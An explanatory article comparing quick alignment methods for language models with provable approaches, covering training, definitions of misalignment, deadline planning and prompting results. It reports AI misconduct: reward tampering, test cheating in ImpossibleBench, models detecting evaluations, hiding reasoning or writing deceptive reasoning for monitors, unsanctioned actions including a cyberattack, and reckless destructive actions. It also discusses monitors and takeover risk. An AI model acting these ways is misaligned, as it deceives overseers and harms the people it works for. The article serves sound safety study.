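# Quickly applicable alignment techniques for large language models, and how they compare with provable approaches

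## Background: how language models are trained and what alignment asks of them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns the rules it follows from examples, rather than having a programmer write them. Chatbots and AI agents both run on such models. An agent connects a model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that it can work through tasks with many steps. AI alignment is the effort to make these models pursue what their developers intend.

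A quick alignment method is a technique that a developer can apply to an existing model or training pipeline within hours to a few months. A provable approach aims at a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated safety property, and may take years. Comparing them requires a rough understanding of how a model is made, because most quick methods are small changes at one point in that process, and a proof about the model would have to cover the billions of numbers it produces, which no person chose.

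### Weights, activations and pretraining

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them and passes the result to the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Through this process, a network can develop features that nobody programmed in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces.

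After training, a model's weights are fixed and are the same for every user and conversation. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they differ with every prompt. An engineer can make a lasting change to the model by changing its weights, or can change its activations while it runs, which has an effect only as long as the intervention continues. Changing the input text takes less work than either.

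Before training, developers collect text and remove duplicates, harmful content, and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge. This is the earliest chance to influence the model, but this method is slow because developers see the effect only after a training run.

In pretraining, which comes next, the network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Commercial developers seldom publish what this takes, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a model with 32 billion weights at the Allen Institute for AI. The main pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. That phase and two shorter ones that followed, on selected data and long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. This is modest by industry standards. Pretraining can occupy tens or hundreds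 of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training small models, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may respond by asking for the capital of Germany, and then of Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. It has the knowledge to answer, but it continues the text instead.

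### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs instructions with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Given a prompt x and a demonstrator's response y*, training adjusts the weights to raise log p(y* | x), the log-probability that the model gives to that response.

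Training a model to imitate examples has limits. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of people using a search engine, including hundreds in which the person got thin results and searched again. When given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile. Adding examples helps only to a point, because no dataset contains every situation the model will encounter.

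In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response y to a prompt x, the response receives a score R(x, y), and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score. Varieties of reinforcement learning differ in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes indirectly from people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the steps. People mark which responses they prefer, and developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response a person would favour. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, under a constraint that keeps the updates from ruining the model's ability to use language. Direct preference optimization, a variant that takes less compute,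 skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

AI feedback uses another language model to judge a model's responses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a version in which developers write a rubric of explicit quality criteria, the judge assesses a response on each, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. This method can score open-ended work that has no single right answer, but the scores depend on how good the judge is. For mathematics and code, developers can often use an ordinary program instead of a judge to check the answer or run the tests.

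Training optimizes a score, which is always a proxy for what the developer wants. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Anyone watching only the score would have missed the decline.

Verma also found that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened abilities the model already had. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts fell by about three. The models and the budget were small, so generalising from these results would be rash. But if alignment training works in a similar way, it may make bad behaviour rarer without removing the capacity for it from the weights.

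The largest developers combine these techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes substantial post-training towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution, with paid workers who choose between responses and probe the model for weaknesses. Post-training is also where trying out an alignment idea starts to become practical, because a developer can start from a finished base model. For Olmo 3, post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 for pretraining, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

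### Deployment

People seldom use a language model by itself. Developers build it into a system that may include web access, filters on inputs and outputs, and a system prompt, which is a block of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Editing the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the new text can apply to every new conversation at once.

Anthropic's June 2026 release shows how this works under time pressure. Tests before release found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of its chat service, and postponed correcting them through training until future releases.

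The same release shows how much developers can change without altering the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, the public version, comes with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect requests in risky areas. When one detects a cybersecurity request, an older model responds instead. Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions, and only a small number of vetted partners may use it. After release, developers keep collecting feedback and monitoring for problems, and they can fine-tune the model again.

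### What alignment means

Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeats a common short definition of alignment, "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", where A is the artificial agent and H is the human. Jiang traces the worry behind this definition, which is older than the field, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people had better make sure a machine's purpose is the one they actually want.

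There is a formal version too. Let U_H(y) be the value that H places on an action y, and U_A(y) the value that guides A. Then A is aligned with H over a set of actions if A ranks every pair as H does: whenever U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂), also U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂). To measure how far an agent falls short, Jiang takes an average over pairs of actions:

L = E | [U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)] |

The definition covers every pair in the set, but the measure averages over sampled pairs, so an agent can score close to zero and still rank a few rare, disastrous pairs the wrong way round. Much of the argument between quick methods and provable approaches is about this difference between agreement on average and agreement on every pair. Both the definition and the measure are also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can write down U_H in full and a network's weights contain no labelled entry for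 U_A.

A definition by cause is more useful for sorting actual failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the paper, misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" is deliberately broad and covers any case where the reason for the harmful output lies in the model or its training, so that someone could in principle detect it from the model's activations, even if the model never states it.

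This separates alignment from capability. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug because its training data never included the right one, it lacks a capability. Shah and colleagues would classify the resulting harm as a mistake, like their example of an agent that burns out a power line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. If the right dose is represented in the model's activations but the model recommends another because raters preferred that answer in training, the model is misaligned, and training it on more pharmacology will not help.

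Defending against malicious users is a separate task from alignment. When a hacker gets a model to help with an attack, the bad intent is the hacker's, and Shah and colleagues call this misuse. The classifiers on Fable 5 defend against misuse. Removing them, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, doesn't change how aligned the weights are. Anthropic did find behaviour in the model with those weights that fits the definition of misalignment. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and analyses of its internals indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive while carrying them out. In practice the two tasks overlap, since post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Neither task ensures that the developers' own intentions are good.

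### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

Suppose a company trains an assistant to delete unneeded files from shared drives. In the training examples, the unneeded files all happen to be more than a year old, and the needed ones are newer. The company tests the assistant on 2,000 more drives of the same sort, and it makes no errors. Then a law firm installs it, and it deletes ten-year-old contracts that are still in force.

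The rules "delete what nobody needs" and "delete what is old" both fit every training example and pass every test, so another 20,000 tests of the same kind could not have distinguished them. They gave different results only on the law firm's drive, which was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples in the assistant's training and tests. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a model learns an unintended goal that is consistent with its training data and leads to bad results in new situations.

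They name a second source of misalignment, specification gaming, in which the training signal rewards the wrong thing. Human raters tend to favour responses that match their own opinions, so a model can earn approval by agreeing with people. In one experiment they cite, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated view of it 80% of the time. Tests that rely on similar raters will have the same flaw. The two sources can also combine. Shah and colleagues describe models that were rewarded during training for small-scale gaming such as flattery, and that occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

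Capability tests have a related weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. Systems often do well in tests before release but less well in real use, partly because test questions have leaked into training data and partly because the tests cover a narrow range of tasks.

Recent models may also be able to detect when they are being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Still, a model's behaviour could depend on whether it detects a test, much as the assistant's depended on the age of a file, and no number of detectable tests would reveal that dependence.

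### Three kinds of claim

People who call a model safe may be claiming quite different things.

Quick methods usually support a claim about past behaviour, such as "it behaved well in these tests", which remains true whatever the model does next. Researchers run the same tests before and after applying a technique, and find less of the bad behaviour.

"It fails at most this often on inputs like these" is a prediction, and tests support it only if they are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after n clean tests. For 2,000 clean tests this is 0.15%, which still allows 1,500 failures a day in a system that does a million jobs a day. The bound does not apply to the law firm,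 because its drive did not come from the population that the company sampled.

The claim that a system cannot violate a property covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried and inputs an attacker would pick. Sampling cannot establish this without testing every input, so provable approaches aim for a proof. Someone must first define the property precisely and, if it concerns events outside the computer, describe mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The proof then applies only to what they wrote. A proof that the file assistant never deletes anything outside the shared drive would be valuable, but it would not have prevented the loss of the contracts. Certainty about a narrow property can be less useful than a rough estimate of the behaviour people care about, or far more useful, depending on the property.

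Shah and colleagues run into these limits when they consider what a safety case for a future system might look like. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One possible argument is that the model should have the right goal because the developer rewarded the right behaviour in training. Shah and colleagues see no clear way to show that the training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. Another approach would be to analyse the finished model so thoroughly that the developer could certify that it produces only safe outputs, without checking every input. In 2025 they judged the field to be far from able to do this.

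So the choice depends partly on time. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that some safety approaches could offer more robust and general theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they will be ready in time, while more ad hoc, empirical approaches will be ready sooner but have some flaws. They thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they prioritized what they call "anytime" techniques, which developers can add to the current training pipeline at short notice. They also listed formal methods, which are mathematical tools for proving properties of software, among the longer-term research bets worth funding, because such work could provide more safety if there is time to finish it.

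## What makes a technique quick to apply and valuable when time is short

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and finds in testing that it sometimes reports unfinished tasks as complete. A rival will probably release a comparable model in ten weeks. The developer can fix the problem only with techniques that already exist and that its engineers can apply to the model they have, so it has to identify those techniques before comparing how well they work.

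### Four tests for a quick method

A quick technique works on existing architectures, meaning the arrangements of layers and connections in a network. Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. If a technique needs a different one, the developer has to start again from pretraining.

A technique that is quick to apply fits the current pipeline, so engineers can add it to pretraining, post-training or deployment without rebuilding the software around those stages. It needs little new data or compute, and the developer can measure its effect within days or weeks, while there is still time to try something else.

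Editing a system prompt passes all four tests. Paying specialists to write a million new demonstrations would work on any transformer and fit the pipeline, but collecting the data would take too long. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to a model's pretraining text. The technique is a borderline case because it needs no new algorithm or architecture, but the developer sees its full effect only after a pretraining run, which takes weeks even for a modest model.

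A developer can measure within a day how often a model misreports its work in test conversations, but not how the model would behave if a customer gave it control of a data centre. A developer in a hurry needs fast measurements, so it will tend to favour techniques that reduce frequent, visible failures, whether or not those failures matter most.

### Research time and application time

"Quick" describes how long a technique takes to apply. Researchers may spend years inventing a technique that an engineer can then apply in an afternoon. One example is value learning, a family of schemes that train advanced AI systems to have human values. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates these schemes as fairly competitive on cost and very competitive on performance, but not competitive on date, because they are probably harder to get right than other proposals and so slower to get working.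 Once one worked, developers could add it to existing systems.

A provable approach could become quick in the same way. If a research group spent ten years building a tool that takes any finished language model and produces a checkable safety proof overnight, a developer could use that tool as easily as any quick method. What matters for a given deadline is the sum of two times:

remaining research time + application time ≤ time until the deadline

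Most quick methods need almost no research time, at least for a first version. For a proof that covers the behaviour people worry about in a large language model, research would take by far the most time, and nobody knows how much.

### Plans for a short deadline

Several researchers have asked what a company should do if powerful AI arrives before alignment research is finished. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

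If Magma deploys its system, the system may turn out to be misaligned, but if Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy one instead. Karnofsky wants Magma to aim for several properties at once, including honesty, legibility (the system helps people understand its reasoning) and corrigibility (it lets people alter it or shut it down). He sees no training method that clearly and robustly produces any of them. He therefore suggests that Magma at least train for a naive version of each, in which the system appears to have the property as far as its most sophisticated supervisors can tell. This is a much lower standard than actually having the property, and the main reason to accept it is a short deadline.

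Some of the measures on Karnofsky's list need no breakthrough. Supervisors can break a hard task into smaller pieces and judge each one separately. They can also give especially large penalties for the kinds of misbehaviour that are hardest to detect, to make up for the cases they miss. Karnofsky concluded that the risk of misaligned AI was serious but not inevitable.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set a tighter limit. He imagined an AI company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumed no major scientific breakthroughs in alignment, no major international treaties and no change in the basic way developers build models. The company would have somewhat better versions of the tools that existed in January 2025.

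Under those assumptions, Hobbhahn thought working out the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet". He put fundamental research in a second layer of priorities, though he still wanted people to continue it. The first layer included tests for bad behaviour, monitoring, security, and efforts to keep models' written reasoning readable and accurate. He was modest about the plan, comparing it to one for a car that includes brakes but not seatbelts or airbags. One reader objected that the plan assumes governments will not react in time. If that assumption is wrong, persuading governments to act might improve safety more than any technique a company could apply in three months.

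Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, favours "anytime" techniques, which developers can add at short notice, because the deadline is uncertain. In Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, a co-author of the plan, describes the company's research as a mixed portfolio. Some of it would make little sense if AI progressed very fast, but the company keeps it because the timing is uncertain.

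The anytime approach assumes, among other things, that developers will keep building AI through learning and search, with growing amounts of computation and data. If progress with these methods stalls, much of the safety research loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away. If a different kind of AI becomes dominant, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider the plan. Quick methods are especially vulnerable to such a change, since they are quick partly because they fit existing models.

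Another assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation and research effort. If this is true, developers can test a safeguard on today's model and expect the result to be informative about the next one. The evidence for continuity is reasonably good. Shah and colleagues cite work that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. Scores on individual tasks sometimes jump, but the survey found only a few cases of a model going from chance level to above 90% in one step.

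Even if progress is continuous in computation and research effort, it may not be continuous in calendar time. If AI systems do much of the research, a year's progress might take weeks. Filan asked what happens when developers need new safeguards every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that developers would have to reassess the risks more and more often, with AI systems doing much of the work, and would have to stop if they could no longer show that it was safe to continue. An anytime plan therefore still depends on developers being willing to stop.

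*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls this plan the best from any leading AI company but objects that it needs at least eight conditions to all hold. If each had an independent 90% chance, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Provable approaches also depend on several conditions, since the specification, the mathematical model of the world and the proof must all be right.

### How much time different plans assume

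Lead time is the time a developer can spend on safety before a competitor overtakes it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much lead time political will could secure.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
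| C | A leading AI company, using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Almost none |

There is also a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the main task is to build political will. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. They are one researcher's judgement, but the size of the gap suggests extra time may matter more than the choice of technique. Even so, he thought most effort should go into improving Plans C and D.

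The same range appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the US and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A draft roadmap for a less cooperative world, where a responsible company has to rely on its own lead, allows 1 to 12 months.

Olmo 3 took about 47 days to pretrain and nine to post-train, which gives a rough idea of what fits into these periods. In two months, the low end of Plan C's range, a developer with similar training times could run post-training six times but pretraining only once. In nine months, it could run pretraining five times. A ten-year research programme to make proofs work on large models fits only into Plan A, unless the work is already well advanced when the period begins.

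### What a technique costs and who will use it

A technique that is ready in time may still go unused because its alignment tax is too high. The alignment tax is the capability, money, compute or time that a developer gives up to use a safety technique. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that if the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version of a system.

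*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the part of the tax that falls on capability:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre stands for the weights before safety training, θ_safe for the weights after it, and Φ for the score on a set of general tests. If a model scores 80 before safety training and 77 afterward, the tax is three points. The tax is negative if the training raises the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests go wrong, recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

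*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes two taxes that a test score doesn't measure. The development tax covers researchers' time, computation and payments for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. In a race, this can matter the most of the three. A technique that adds three weeks uses up very little of a company's two-year lead, but a third of a nine-week lead.

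The acceptable alignment tax depends on what the technique protects. Hobbhahn thinks developers should accept double the running cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones, if this keeps models' reasoning understandable to people. He admitted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay this either.

The alignment tax matters even more when competitors decide whether to adopt a technique. If only one careful company uses it, other developers' models remain unchanged. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to misuse a model can switch to a less secure system. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to general capabilities. Publishing a technique that fits into every developer's pipeline may therefore do more good than perfecting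 one that only its inventors can use.

Competition can also undo one company's restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The case shows how quickly a customer can find another supplier, though OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns and so is hardly a careless replacement.

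### Which failures it prevents, and for how long

A technique can prevent most of a model's bad behaviour and still leave most of the risk. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 false reports a year that cost $10 each, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of destroying records worth $100 million. The false reports cost $10,000 a year, and the rare disaster costs $100,000 a year on average. Preventing 95% of the false reports would save $9,500 a year. Halving the chance of the disaster would save $50,000 a year on average, although the developer would probably see no difference in any test.

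For ordinary harms, a developer can release a product cautiously, observe what goes wrong and correct it. Shah and colleagues say this approach is inadequate for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. This is a strong argument for work on guarantees, because waiting for test results would be useless for this kind of failure, but it provides no method for doing the same analysis on a language model.

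A technique is also worth more if it fails in different cases from the safeguards a developer already has. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same actions. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out which safeguards fail together.

Finally, the effect has to last. Developers keep training models after making them safe, to add skills or to produce smaller, cheaper versions. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion weights, found that post-training and knowledge distillation (training one model to imitate another) may systematically weaken safety alignment. It recommends treating safety as an explicit constraint or goal during these stages. A team with only a weekend to apply a technique may have to reapply it after every update, and that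 time is part of the alignment tax.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how timing, adoption and effectiveness interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Define the value of a method as

V = P(ready by the deadline) × P(developers adopt it) × share of risk removed

Suppose that powerful AI will arrive in 1, 5 or 15 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A quick method is ready in every case, has a 0.9 chance of adoption and removes 20% of the risk. A provable approach has a 0.5 chance of adoption and removes 90% of the risk, but may not be ready.

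| Time until the deadline | Probability | Quick method ready | Provable approach ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 15 years | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The quick method scores 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The provable approach's overall chance of being ready is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.216, so it scores 0.216 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.10. On these numbers, the quick method is worth nearly twice as much, even though it removes less than a quarter as much risk when both work.

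If the deadline is certainly 15 years away, the provable approach scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, which is the higher score. It scores higher whenever its chance of being ready is above 0.4. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore still disagree about which method to fund, because one expects powerful AI in three years and the other in twenty.

The result also depends on adoption and on how much risk the quick method removes. With the original mix of deadlines, the provable approach would score 0.175, almost a tie, if developers were as likely to adopt it as the quick method. A law requiring proofs for certain systems might make adoption equally likely without making the proofs arrive any sooner. If the quick method removes only 10% of the risk instead of 20%, it scores 0.09 and loses. The share of risk it removes is probably the hardest number to estimate, since tests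 are least likely to reveal the worst failures.

The higher score also doesn't determine where the next researcher should work. Suppose extra effort would raise the provable approach's chance of being ready in 15 years from 0.5 to 0.6. That adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0135 to its value. The same effort on the quick method would add as much if it raised the share of risk the method removes from 20% to 21.5%. Either could be the better use of a year. A developer can also use both methods. If the two work independently, and the provable approach removes 90% of the risk the quick method leaves, the pair scores about 0.26, more than either alone.

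### What the calculation leaves out

The formula scores each method separately, but some methods work only together. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless if it can't understand that reasoning, and training that keeps the reasoning readable prevents no harm if nobody reads it. Each would score zero on its own, so a developer who funded methods in order of their scores would fund neither, even if the pair would remove a third of the risk.

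The formula also assumes that a method can't make things worse. Karnofsky warns about a natural quick fix, penalising bad behaviour whenever it appears and trusting the system once the bad behaviour stops. He thinks this would effectively train the system to be patient, avoid detection and misbehave only when it could succeed. Hobbhahn is less certain, writing that punishing a model each time it schemes (secretly works against its developers) may lead to less scheming or to better hidden scheming, and that researchers could find out much more about which to expect. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, for the same reason.

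A negative share of risk removed can represent this danger. For example, a fix might have a 70% chance of removing 20% of the risk and a 30% chance of hiding the problem so well that the risk rises by 50%. Its average effect is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01, so the developer would do slightly better to leave the model alone. The bad behaviour disappears from the test used for training in both cases, so the developer needs a different test to tell them apart. The time to run that test should count as part of the time the fix takes.

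### How short time is now

Nobody knows the deadline, but many people inside the leading companies already think safety work is falling behind. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that more than 1,100 AI employees from several companies had petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the field has no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

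The most serious account so far is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which the news site Axios published on November 24. More than two dozen sources described models inside the two companies that are far more powerful than any the companies have released, and that are difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

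The sources also said that the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a deceptive version of it to satisfy monitors. If so, quick methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning are becoming less useful when companies need them most. The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff, so the report is better evidence of a serious internal debate than of how dangerous any particular model is.

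An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

Lead time is partly a company's choice. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that month that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Taking a few more weeks for safety work has some commercial cost, but it may make a method that takes two months to apply usable.

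Some safeguards must be in place well before a model is released. Fortune reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A filter on a public chatbot would not have prevented these actions. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

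## Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged

The quickest methods leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can change the text the model reads, generate several responses and keep the best one, alter the activations while the model runs, or put a separate program between the model and its users. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods avoid the cost of a training run and let a developer change the goal without retraining. Many also work on models available only through a provider's interface.

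| Method | Access it needs | Time to a first version | Extra running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | Minutes to hours | A longer input |
| Best-of-n sampling | Output text and a scorer | Hours, if a scorer exists | About n times the generation |
| Guided decoding | Probabilities of each token | Hours to days | At least one more model run per token |
| Steering | Activations | About a day | Almost none |
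| Guardrail classifiers | Input and output text | Hours for an existing classifier, weeks for a new one | A smaller model run per check |

The times are rough estimates for a team that already has the model running. They leave out testing, which can take much longer than applying the method.

### Prompting

A language model gives each response y a probability p(y | x) that depends on the input x. Adding a system prompt s changes this to p(y | s, x), which can be very different.

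*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often AI agents cheat under different prompts. The agents received programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to report that 7 is not prime, so they could pass only by cheating. With a loosely worded prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks. When the prompt instead included a few sentences instructing it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%.

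The strict prompt worked less well on another model and on harder tasks. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On harder tasks that involved many files, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. Giving the agent a way to hand a faulty task to a human worked better for GPT-5, cutting its rate from 54% to 9%, but helped Opus 4.1 much less. Developers therefore have to test a prompt on the model and the kind of work it is meant for.

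Models can also stop following their instructions over the course of a conversation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models rules to follow throughout long conversations. The models kept to between 62.4% and 100% of the rules, depending on the model. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still repeat the rule it was breaking, so asking a model whether it remembers its instructions is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

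*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found equally mixed results. Some papers found that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe outputs. Others found that models followed values from their training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than user-defined values. The review warns that US and EU policies that treat system prompts as a means of control may create a false sense of control.

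A prompt can include examples as well as instructions, and in 2023 this briefly looked like a possible substitute for post-training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared post-trained models with their base versions token by token. The post-trained model chose the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in stylistic words, such as "However" or "Thank", and in the wording of refusals.

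Lin and colleagues concluded that base models already had most of the knowledge they needed. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general rules and three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the post-trained versions.

The result has held up poorly on stronger models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* using MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. Llama 2 70B scored 7.11 with URIAL, close to the post-trained version's 7.20. But Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL against 8.74 for its post-trained version, and GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 against 8.99. The gap was larger in the second turn, partly because URIAL's examples had only one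 turn. Adding more examples helped at first, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

Some of URIAL's apparent success also came from having the model always pick the most likely token, which keeps a base model from drifting off topic. With that setting, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on MT-Bench with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Prompting can make a base model usable within an hour, but it hasn't replaced post-training. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary answers, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about how a model behaves when it could benefit from misbehaving.

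### Choosing among outputs

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to the same prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs only the model's outputs and a way to score them. Unusually for a quick method, it has mathematical guarantees that hold for any language model.

Suppose the model gives a response y with probability p(y). Best-of-n can return y only if y is among the n draws, and the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p(y))ⁿ, which is at most n × p(y). So if pₙ(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns y,

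pₙ(y) ≤ n × p(y)

Best-of-16 can make a one-in-a-million response at most 16 times as likely, so choosing among 16 attempts will rarely help if the model almost never gives the right answer.

Another bound limits how far the whole distribution of responses can move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[pₙ(y)/p(y)] over the responses that best-of-n returns. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

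D(pₙ ‖ p) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The highest of n draws lands at position u with density n uⁿ⁻¹. If each individual response has a tiny probability, the divergence is approximately

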